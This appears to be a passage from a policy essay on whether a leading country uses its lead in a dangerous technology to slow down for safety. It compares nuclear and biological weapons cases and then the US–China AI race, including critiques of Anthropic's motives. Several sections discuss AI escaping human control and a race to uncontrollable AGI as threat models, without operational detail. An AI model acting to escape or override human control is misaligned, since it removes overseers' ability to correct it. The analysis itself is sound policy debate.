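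Sakharov knew the Soviet weapons programme from the inside, though he did not take part in Stalin's decisions. Other evidence supports his view. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says Stalin suspected that the earlier American plan for international control was a way to make the US monopoly permanent. According to a notice in Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubts that American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have changed Stalin's course.

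Sakharov and York mostly answer different questions, though people often set them against each other. Sakharov's judgment is a strong objection to the majority's hope that the United States could lead by example, but York had already assumed that the example would fail. York's case for waiting rests on the American stockpile and on how quickly the United States could catch up, and Soviet bad faith refutes neither point. He thought the chance of avoiding hydrogen bombs altogether was much less than even, but he considered it worth a small risk, especially if delay had brought the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been.

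The Fermi-Rabi pledge might have survived Soviet distrust better than unilateral restraint, because it did not require either country to trust the other's word about testing. The United States had detected the Soviet explosion of 1949 from far away, and it later detected Joe 4. McMahon doubted that American instruments could identify a fusion explosion, and he asked what good it would do to learn of a Soviet Super if the United States was by then too far behind to respond. By York's dates, the United States could have caught up before the Soviet Union turned a few test devices into an arsenal, which partly answers McMahon's question. Bundy thinks a ban on hydrogen bomb tests deserved serious study, though he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted one. He found no sign that Acheson ever examined the idea or that anyone presented it to Truman.

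Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given. If the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough, he writes, no president could have escaped severe political damage. In York's scenario, the public would have learned in August 1953 that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb using fusion, after the American government had chosen not to build one. A president could have pointed to the King fission bomb and to more than a thousand atomic bombs, but only by revealing closely guarded secrets.

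## Other national leads and whether they were spent on caution

Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb is a single case, and other leaders might have chosen differently. A historical case is a good test of the fifth premise if it has four features:

1. One country is clearly ahead in a dangerous technology.
2. A rival is trying to catch up.
3. The leader deliberately slows down or gives the technology up.
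4. It does so for the sake of safety or restraint.

A leader with no rival in pursuit risks little by stopping. If the fourth feature is missing, the leader may have stopped only because the technology was useless or too expensive. Even in a case with all four features, the lead may have had nothing to do with the decision. The five cases below are the best-known candidates. All are American and four concern nuclear weapons, so they cannot show how leading countries behave in general.

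### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

From 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 1946 it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the offer developed. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so none would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but it would keep working on atomic weapons until the authority existed.

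Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan in June 1946, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He insisted that the Security Council veto should not protect violators from punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed the location of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its ore deposits, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

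The Soviet counterproposal, from the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, put disarmament before controls. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, and committees would work out the controls. Only the United States had any bombs at the time, so no other country would have had to disarm.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, Moscow objected that the Baruch Plan would stop the Soviet programme and leave the United States with decisive superiority until everyone had settled the details. Soviet officials also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American attack. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think military parity between the two countries is one of the few changes that might have made a deal possible. This fits the earlier point that a long lead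 can leave no terms acceptable to both sides.

The negotiations did not slow bomb production. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech, and its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. Growth was slow at first only because many scientists had left Los Alamos and the reactors that made plutonium were wearing out.

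The US nuclear monopoly seems to have made American officials complacent about an arms race. Most looked no more than a decade ahead, and many expected to keep the monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Others wanted to use the lead while it lasted. Several generals favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on the United States to threaten war.

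### The missile gap that favoured the United States

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 Kennedy's officials had concluded that the United States was ahead.

Satellite photographs then showed how large the American lead was. Intelligence officials had projected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) records. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50.

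Two days after that estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Kennedy for more missiles in a memorandum, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces* (1961), now in the National Security Archive. Carl Kaysen, then a White House adviser, says in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that McNamara wanted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 576 missiles on submarines. Kaysen and his colleagues thought this was at least twice as many as needed. They argued that 500 or 600 land-based missiles and a smaller submarine fleet would deter an attack, and that the United States needed fewer missiles to destroy Soviet forces now that it knew how small those forces were.

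Kennedy sided with McNamara. Kaysen attributes the choice to Kennedy's campaign promises, pressure from Democrats in Congress, and the Air Force, some of whose requests were for perhaps 10,000 missiles. McNamara later stressed how little officials had known about Soviet forces. This lack of knowledge excuses the fears of 1960 better than the decision of 1961, since the White House had the new estimate and used it in its arguments. McNamara had also received a Pentagon study in January which concluded that American forces could retaliate even against threats "larger by far" than intelligence indicated (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*).

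The lead also made it easier to consider an attack. During the Berlin crisis that summer, Kaysen and a Pentagon official outlined a limited first strike, partly because the Soviet Union had so few missiles to destroy. Kaysen says neither thought carrying it out was a good idea.

In October 1961 Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech. A year later the Soviet Union was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians see partly as a cheap way to make up for its weakness. By American estimates, it also expanded its intercontinental force, from between 105 and 120 launchers in October 1963 to more than 700 in 1967. A 1968 broadcast, reproduced in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), reported unofficial estimates that the Soviet Union had matched the thousand or so American launchers. The American lead in these missiles had lasted about seven years.

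The United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967, although planners had once aimed for 1,300, and it let the Soviet Union catch up. But by then more missiles would have added little. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara counted more than 2,200 weapons on alert and said that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. From 1970 the United States put several warheads on each of many missiles, so the number of weapons kept rising. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. A leader in AI would therefore have less reason to stop.

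### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States stopped nuclear testing for almost three years while its main rival, the Soviet Union, was still strong. The United States was ahead in warheads, but after the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that they were behind in missiles.

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to nuclear testing. It did so at the end of March 1958, just after a series of its own tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The public was already worried about radioactive fallout. In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2016), a former American negotiator recalls large demonstrations, especially in England.

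President Eisenhower's science advisers gave him another reason to stop nuclear testing. They thought a halt by both countries would preserve an American technical advantage that further testing would erode. The lead therefore contributed to the halt, but the advisers wanted to keep it rather than give up any of it for the sake of caution. A joint halt suits whoever is ahead because it leaves both sides where they are. Chinese critics suspect the same motive behind American calls to pace AI development.

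In 1959 Eisenhower extended the moratorium on nuclear tests by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. TIME reported that the moratorium was seriously hindering research on compact weapons that would produce less fallout. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) recounts that weapons makers pushed for new tests throughout.

Negotiators in Geneva could not agree on inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspections would reveal how much they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver.

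On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began the next day. A chronology published by the human rights group ICAAD lists two October explosions with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons. Nikita Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany (Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). Kennedy accused him of preparing the tests while negotiations continued. The United States exploded a small device underground on 15 September but was not ready for a large atmospheric series until April 1962.

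Critics of pauses can fairly cite this case, because a rival used the time to prepare a surprise. But the United States kept its lead. In 1963, McNamara defended the treaty that banned all but underground tests by saying that no single series of Soviet tests could win a "significant or permanent lead" (TIME's *The Atomic Arsenal*). He had reason to be reassuring because he wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, but the missile counts support his claim. Breaking an AI agreement could bring a much larger gain, as Aschenbrenner warns.

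### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive measures, such as vaccines. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and others in signing a convention that banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and military planners disliked weapons that worked slowly and depended on the wind. But secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker reviews a book that suggests Nixon was partly reacting to a 1968 accident in Utah that killed 3,000 sheep. Tucker objects that the accident involved nerve gas,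 not germs. He finds it more plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon that hostile poor countries could use to counter the American nuclear arsenal.

If Tucker is right, a lead in nuclear weapons helped cause the renunciation. A country that dominates an expensive kind of weapon has good reason to discourage cheap alternatives. This gives it no reason to hold back on the expensive kind, which frontier AI more closely resembles.

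The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. Soviet leaders might have dismissed American restraint on the hydrogen bomb in the same way, as Sakharov thought. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

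The United States seems to have lost nothing by ending its biological weapons program, while the Soviet Union continued its own and had a deadly accident. But American restraint did not persuade the Soviets to stop, and outsiders took almost two decades to learn the scale of their cheating. A secret lead in AI could do much more harm in that time than a secret stock of anthrax did.

### The end of American nuclear testing in 1992

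The halt to American nuclear tests has lasted longer than almost anyone expected. The Soviet Union again stopped first. It held its last test in October 1990, and a year later Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium. Boris Yeltsin extended it and asked Washington to reciprocate, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019).

Congress forced a nine-month halt to nuclear tests on President George H. W. Bush. In August 1992, 51 Democrats and 17 Republicans in the Senate voted for the halt, which he opposed (Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*). He reluctantly signed it on 2 October as part of a spending bill that also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

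LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban* describes the halt's three stages. The United States would hold no tests for nine months. It could then hold up to 15 in just over three years, but only to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. After September 1996 it would stop permanently unless Russia or its partners tested. The law therefore set a clear condition for resuming tests, which most proposals for slowing AI lack.

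The United States never used the 15 tests. President Clinton extended the moratorium and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, though the Senate later rejected it. The last American test, on 23 September 1992, was the 1,054th according to *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider nuclear* (Hruby, 2022). *The last US nuclear weapons test took place 26 years ago today* (Fernholz, 2018) puts the total at 1,030 because it leaves out 24 joint tests with Britain.

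Several things made it easy to stop testing, and the most important was probably the collapse of the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had made almost the same offer in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet testing for about 18 months, and President Reagan refused to join him. The United States was well ahead in the number of tests both times, but by 1992 its rival was Russia, which could barely afford its arsenal.

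Clinton's Stockpile Stewardship Program also provided a substitute for testing. It uses supercomputers, laboratory experiments and the records of a thousand explosions to judge whether old weapons still work. But the government built most of it after testing had stopped, so it better explains why the halt lasted than why it began. Fernholz also credits protests at the Nevada test site and a political campaign, without which a reluctant president could probably have gone on testing.

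Russia extended its moratorium 11 days after Bush signed the law. China tested until July 1996, but the United States did not resume testing. China held about 45 tests in all, far too few to threaten the American lead. Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, credits the American law with prompting other countries to stop, and notes that only North Korea had tested since 1998. But Russia and France had suspended testing before the law passed, so the United States was following their example as much as setting one.

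The halt to nuclear testing is a poor guide to AI in one respect. Its opponents said that engineers needed explosions to make weapons safer, so Congress had to weigh stopping against safety work, whereas a pause in AI training is meant to allow time for safety work. In none of the five cases did a leader pause to learn how to control its own technology.

### Lists of technologies that countries gave up

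In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Matthijs Maas finds a surprising number of promising technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still need proper study.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower set of cases, in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the project's finished studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test treatments or vaccines.

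Lists of cases of technological restraint are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They can't show how often a leading country chooses caution, because researchers find the cases by looking for restraint. A hundred examples would mean restraint was common if there had been 120 temptations, but rare if there had been 10,000. Estimating the rate would require listing every country that led in a dangerous technology and counting how many slowed down, and no study seems to have done this.

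It is also hard to know how tempting a technology was. AI Impacts values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but most of that benefit would go to the world as a whole, so no single government has given up nearly that much. Few of the examples involve a rival close behind. Some apparent restraint is really secrecy. A researcher making a list in 1980 would probably have included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was secretly still developing them.

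*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules can prevent a new invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading, because many countries can copy but few have the wealth, skills and institutions to innovate. If so, a leader that stops may also hold back its followers. The nuclear record supports this only partially. Spies helped the Soviet Union copy the first American atomic bomb, but Soviet scientists worked out the hydrogen bomb themselves.

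The table applies the four-part test to the five cases. "Cause" means the lead gave officials a reason for restraint, and "permitted" means it made restraint less risky but didn't give them a reason for it.

| Case | Clear lead | Rival in pursuit | Deliberate restraint | Motive of safety or restraint | Role of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Offered, but production continued | Partly | Permitted the offer |
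| Missile build-up after 1961 | Yes | Yes | No, until a ceiling in 1967 | No | No visible role |
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | In warheads | Yes | Yes, jointly | Yes, mainly fallout | Partly a cause, because a joint halt would preserve it |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Uncertain | Yes, in secret | Yes | Partly | Partly a cause, but the lead was in nuclear weapons |
| End of nuclear testing, 1992 | Yes | Barely | Yes, after Russia | Yes, mainly arms control | Permitted |

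## Whether the argument mainly serves to justify racing

Leading countries have rarely slowed down because they were ahead. Critics of the margin-for-safety argument suspect that people will cite safety to justify building a lead in AI and then never use that lead to slow down. They make four charges: nobody could control the AI that the winner would build, the reasoning never gives anyone grounds to stop, its proponents exaggerate the rivalry or profit from it, and every competitor can make the same argument.

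### A prize nobody can control

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* against the entente strategy in October 2024. His argument has five steps:

1. The strategy tells democracies to scale up AI quickly, which in practice means racing to AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.
2. If the United States races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
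3. Engineers will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it.
4. Whichever country finishes first will therefore lose control of its AI, and both countries will lose everything. In an ordinary arms race, the winner at least ends up better off than the loser.
5. Each country therefore does better by not building AGI until it knows how to control it.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about control. Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, complains that most alignment research trains models not to say bad things, when it should aim for models that don't want bad things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also argues that any company with a working plan for control would publish it, because it would rather lose the race to a controlled AGI than to an uncontrolled one. This second argument is less convincing,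 because a detailed safety plan could also reveal how a company trains its models.

Tegmark would have governments allow "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Developers would have to prove quantitatively that their systems are safe, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He cites limits of one failure in a million hours for an engine and one meltdown in a million years for a reactor. He expects China to adopt such standards for its own protection, and the US and Chinese governments could then press other countries to follow. He thinks AGI would be worth the wait if this delayed it by a couple of decades.

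In the discussion below the essay, a commenter called Noosphere89 suggests that the two camps fear different disasters. The commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. Someone with those beliefs might risk losing control of AI to prevent a dictatorship. Another commenter points out that the two dangers are linked, because a dictator can only use AI that people still control:

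P(permanent dictatorship) = P(dictatorship if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

Suppose both camps put the first factor at 60 percent. Someone who thinks people have a 90 percent chance of keeping control then gets a 54 percent chance of permanent dictatorship, while someone who puts that chance at 20 percent gets 12 percent. So they could agree about the Chinese Communist Party and still disagree about the race. Tegmark answers that even people who fear dictatorship far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. In the meantime, he says, both countries could build controllable AI and go on deterring each other as they do now.

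Other commenters doubt that tool AI is a realistic alternative. One asks what would happen to o1, OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time, since nobody could numerically guarantee its safety. A country that banned such models might fall behind one that allowed them. Another warns that an obedient assistant could help someone build an uncontrollable system, and Tegmark agrees that the standards would have to ban unrestricted assistants too. Noosphere89 thinks developers can be confident in an AI system without mathematical guarantees if they combine several imperfect safeguards and teach it human values before it becomes very capable.

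Tegmark quotes the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that the only winning move is not to play. The most damaging reply comes from a commenter who objects that the winning move is agreement. If China builds AGI anyway, American restraint removes only one of two dangerous projects. Another commenter asks what Tegmark would advise if there were compelling evidence that China was racing and would not cooperate. If nobody can control AGI, such evidence is no reason for the United States to build it, because coming first would bring no benefit. But if another year or two of work would give engineers a fair chance of controlling it, who comes first matters a great deal.

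Tegmark's essay is therefore a stronger objection to the entente strategy, which includes no slowdown, than to the argument for a margin. Proponents of a margin agree that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and want to use the lead to find out. But if that takes a couple of decades, as Tegmark thinks it might, a 24-month lead would help little. *The Manhattan Trap* likewise concludes that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because it could start a war.

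### When the lead would be large enough

The argument gives a country a reason to race whether it is behind and needs to catch up or ahead and needs to keep its lead. A proponent can say that chip controls are working and should continue if American models pull further ahead, and that the United States must hurry if Chinese models get closer. If a wider lead and a narrower one both support racing, changes in the lead can't be used to decide when to stop.

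The charge that the argument mainly serves to justify racing fits American officials best. Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies, and Bessent said nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Neither man described a lead large enough to let the country slow down.

Amodei has a better answer, since he already thinks the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. But his company's chosen precaution, a 14-day wait, requires hardly any lead, and he has not said how large a lead would justify the extra year or two he hopes for.

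Rearranging the earlier formula for spendable time gives the gap a country needs to stop for T months:

G = v(T + R)

The table gives this gap for three rival speeds (v), again with a reserve (R) of one month.

| Length of the stop | Rival at half speed | Ordinary speed | Triple speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 39 months |
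| 24 months | 12.5 months | 25 months | 75 months |

Wang estimates that China is six to nine months behind. If so, the United States may already be far enough ahead to stop for six months, provided China does not speed up. A proponent who thinks the lead is still too short should be able to explain why, perhaps because China would speed up, because the United States should keep more of its lead in reserve, or because six months would achieve too little. Evidence could strengthen or weaken each of these reasons.

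A company or government has good reasons not to publish a fixed threshold. China's rate of progress is uncertain and could change quickly, so the right threshold might change too. Publishing it would also tempt Chinese companies to hide their best models, so that the United States would overestimate its lead and stop too soon. But these reasons don't justify having no threshold at all. The company or government could disclose it privately to auditors or a congressional committee, who could later check whether it had kept its word.

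### Who gains from talk of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. He considers belief in such a race dangerous because it may lead governments to abandon safety rules and cooperation, and so start the race they fear. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, for instance by making careful public debate harder.

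The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, focuses more on claims about AGI itself. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that companies use the prospect of AGI to make every other concern look minor. People who believe a technology is about to solve humanity's biggest problems may overlook the energy it uses, the jobs it eliminates and the power it concentrates. A rival close behind gives governments another reason to hurry and to help the companies building the technology.

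Both criticisms could be right without refuting the argument for a margin. Chinese companies could catch up with a paused leader just by continuing to improve their models, as they have for years, even if they are not racing to superintelligence. And if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing, China would probably speed up less in response to an American lead, so the United States could safely slow down for longer. Exaggerating China's determination therefore helps the case for building a lead, for example through chip controls, but weakens the case for using that lead to pause.

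Critics direct the charge of self-interest mostly at Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Tegmark and Irving. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

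*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center supports the statement with three complaints: Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February it dropped its commitments to pause alone, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The range of signatories is impressive but proves less than it seems to. Some want AI built as fast as possible and others want to stop it, so they could agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy without agreeing on what it should do.

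The statement does not mention China or a national lead, but it questions the motives of the company that argues most prominently for a lead. Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories all recognise the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." The same danger could apply to a country. But Hendrycks also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends that the United States stay competitive in AI, so it is possible to distrust Anthropic and still take the rivalry seriously.

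Anthropic does not seem to have answered the complaints one by one. A spokesperson told Fortune, for an article about the company's break with the safety movement, that Anthropic wanted to show that careful developers can succeed commercially and to make companies compete on safety (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). That does not explain why it dropped the pause commitments. Amodei had given a more specific defence in October, saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control, as reported by Constantin (2026, *I take responsibility*). Both decisions presumably cost the company sales, although refusing Chinese customers also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to distil its models.

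Critics in China and the US see commercial or political ambition in Amodei's September essay. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which reprints a Global Times article, treats his proposed restrictions on China as a way to hold back competitors. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), the American journalist Alex Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war, though he grants that Amodei is better on regulation and safety than his rivals. The commercial explanation fits chip controls and limits on distillation well, since these mainly hurt other companies, but it fits Amodei's proposals to delay frontier models less well, since they would also delay Anthropic's own.

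### An argument every side can use

Around the start of November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that careful companies, employees and countries must stop building dangerous AI even if others carry on. He calls any attempt to get a worldwide pause "Plan A" and everything people might do without one "Plan C". According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Plan A is best but will probably fail, so people should not ruin Plan C while pursuing Plan A.

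Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on 28 November. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes Plan C in four steps:

1. The companies that care about alignment race, and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They concentrate on making one AI system as safe as possible.
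4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin compares this with an openly nationalist post by an American technology entrepreneur. He writes that the tone is very different but the plans are the same in practice, since both hold that AI is dangerous, that we are the good side, and that we should therefore build it first. He also draws on an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander called violence a symmetric weapon because it works as well for bad people as for good ones, whereas honest debate favours whoever is right. Buterin says a plan to win by getting ahead is the opposite of the fairness Alexander used to defend. If two sides are equally sure of their cause and neither shows mercy, both may be ruined.

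Alexander answered that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, and that his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If bargaining fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. He argues by comparison that someone can hate war without wanting good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He also favours mutual nuclear disarmament, but would not ask one country to give up all its weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

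In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI different. He imagines that Mexico's government discovers drug cartels arming to overthrow it. A militia plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another example, two countries each stockpile enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, one of them supposedly to stop the other.

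Ukraine's weapons mainly threaten its enemy, while the militias and stockpiles in Pace's examples threaten everyone. Proponents of a lead want the margin because their own country's AI systems could be dangerous, so Pace's examples are closer to their view. But the government in his first example has the power to arrest both groups. The United States has similar power over its own companies, but nobody has it over the United States and China. Alexander's case for not stopping alone is therefore stronger when applied to countries than to American companies.

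The exchange is about companies, but almost the same reasoning applies to countries. Alexander's definition of SURA even includes the demand that a safety-minded United States restrict AI while China continues. If "democracies" replaces "companies that care about alignment" in Buterin's summary, the first three steps become the argument that democracies should get ahead, pause at the dangerous point, and use the time for safety. Chinese officials could make the same case for a Chinese lead by arguing that their government can control its companies better than Washington can control American ones.

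Suppose both governments accept the argument, and each expects an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it wins by a wide margin, 60 percent if its rival does, and 50 percent if the race is close. If both try for a wide lead and neither gets one, each is left with a 50 percent chance. By its own estimates, each would have done better to let the other win by a wide margin.

Proponents can fairly reply that one side may be right. If American developers are more careful, that remains true even when a Chinese official says the same of China's developers. But this reply requires evidence of greater care that people outside the United States could accept, and it will not stop China from acting on its own view.

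Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for the failure of a worldwide pause, but he thinks reasonable calls to stop could improve the odds of both plans. Irving, who defends conditional pauses, complains that Alexander mostly attacks a weaker version of unilateral pausing and admits this only late in his post.

### Why a suspicious motive does not settle the question

Anthropic would benefit from chip controls whether or not they made AI safer, so its interest in them doesn't show that the controls fail. The underlying claim is also plausible, because a close race leaves less room for caution no matter who says so. If critics persuaded only the most careful developers to give up their lead, less careful ones would have more influence over how the race ended.

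In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) gives the economic version of this reply. He thinks a company needs some market power as well as a lead to afford costly precautions, such as closer monitoring during training. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His argument should also be judged on its merits.

But a proponent's motive does affect how much weight its word deserves. Suppose an observer at first thinks a company is equally likely to want its lead for safety or to be using safety as a pretext. If 95 percent of sincere companies and 90 percent of insincere ones would say they wanted a margin for safety, hearing the company say so raises the observer's belief in its sincerity only from 50 to 51 percent. If instead the company does something that 80 percent of sincere companies but only 20 percent of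 insincere ones would do, that belief rises to 80 percent.

### Signs of a sincere use

The most useful signs are therefore actions that someone who only wanted to win would have reason to avoid. The table lists six and gives Anthropic's record on each as of early December 2026.

| Conduct | Why a pretender would avoid it | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a trigger for slowing down | Outsiders could see a broken promise | Published a trigger for 14-day waits, but none for a longer stop |
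| Accepting costs | It loses sales or time | Held Mythos back, delayed a training run and paused general releases |
| Supporting binding rules | It could not change its mind later | Amodei outlined a federal law, but critics say the company weakened other bills |
| Admitting outside inspectors | They could expose it | Admitted embedded evaluators, but redacted much of METR's evidence |
| Offering the rival restraint it can check | It gives up some advantage | Amodei supports verified coordination, but also wants tighter chip controls |
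| Slowing down more as the lead grows | It wants to win by as much as possible | Not yet tested |

Anthropic does better on these signs than a company that used safety only as a slogan would, but most of its concessions have required little sacrifice. Lifland estimates that its six-week training delay hardly postpones dangerous capabilities. The four-month delay to Mythos is better evidence, but it may not have slowed the development of later models, since the company could use Mythos internally while customers waited.

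Supporting binding rules is a good test of a company's sincerity only if the rules are stricter than the ones they replace. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that it was not clearly better than passing no bill at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company might ask for one national rule because it sincerely prefers that to fifty state ones, or because it wants weaker rules.

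A sincere proponent should also object when allies misuse the argument, for example when an official cites China to reject a rule that would delay a model by a week. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety movement, complains that people who accepted such strategic arguments almost never called out others for misusing them. Speaking up would risk a proponent's access to officials, and someone using safety as a pretext would have no reason to take that risk.

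The same signs apply to governments. Trump and Bessent hardly need a pretext, because they say openly that they want to win. A president who claimed to want the lead for safety could show it by stating how large a lead would require American companies to slow down, and by asking Congress to make that rule hard for a successor to cancel.

The last sign in the table may soon give the clearest evidence about Anthropic. The company hopes the American lead will double from eight months to sixteen. If it does, and Anthropic still waits only 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, it will be hard to believe that the company wanted the extra months for safety.
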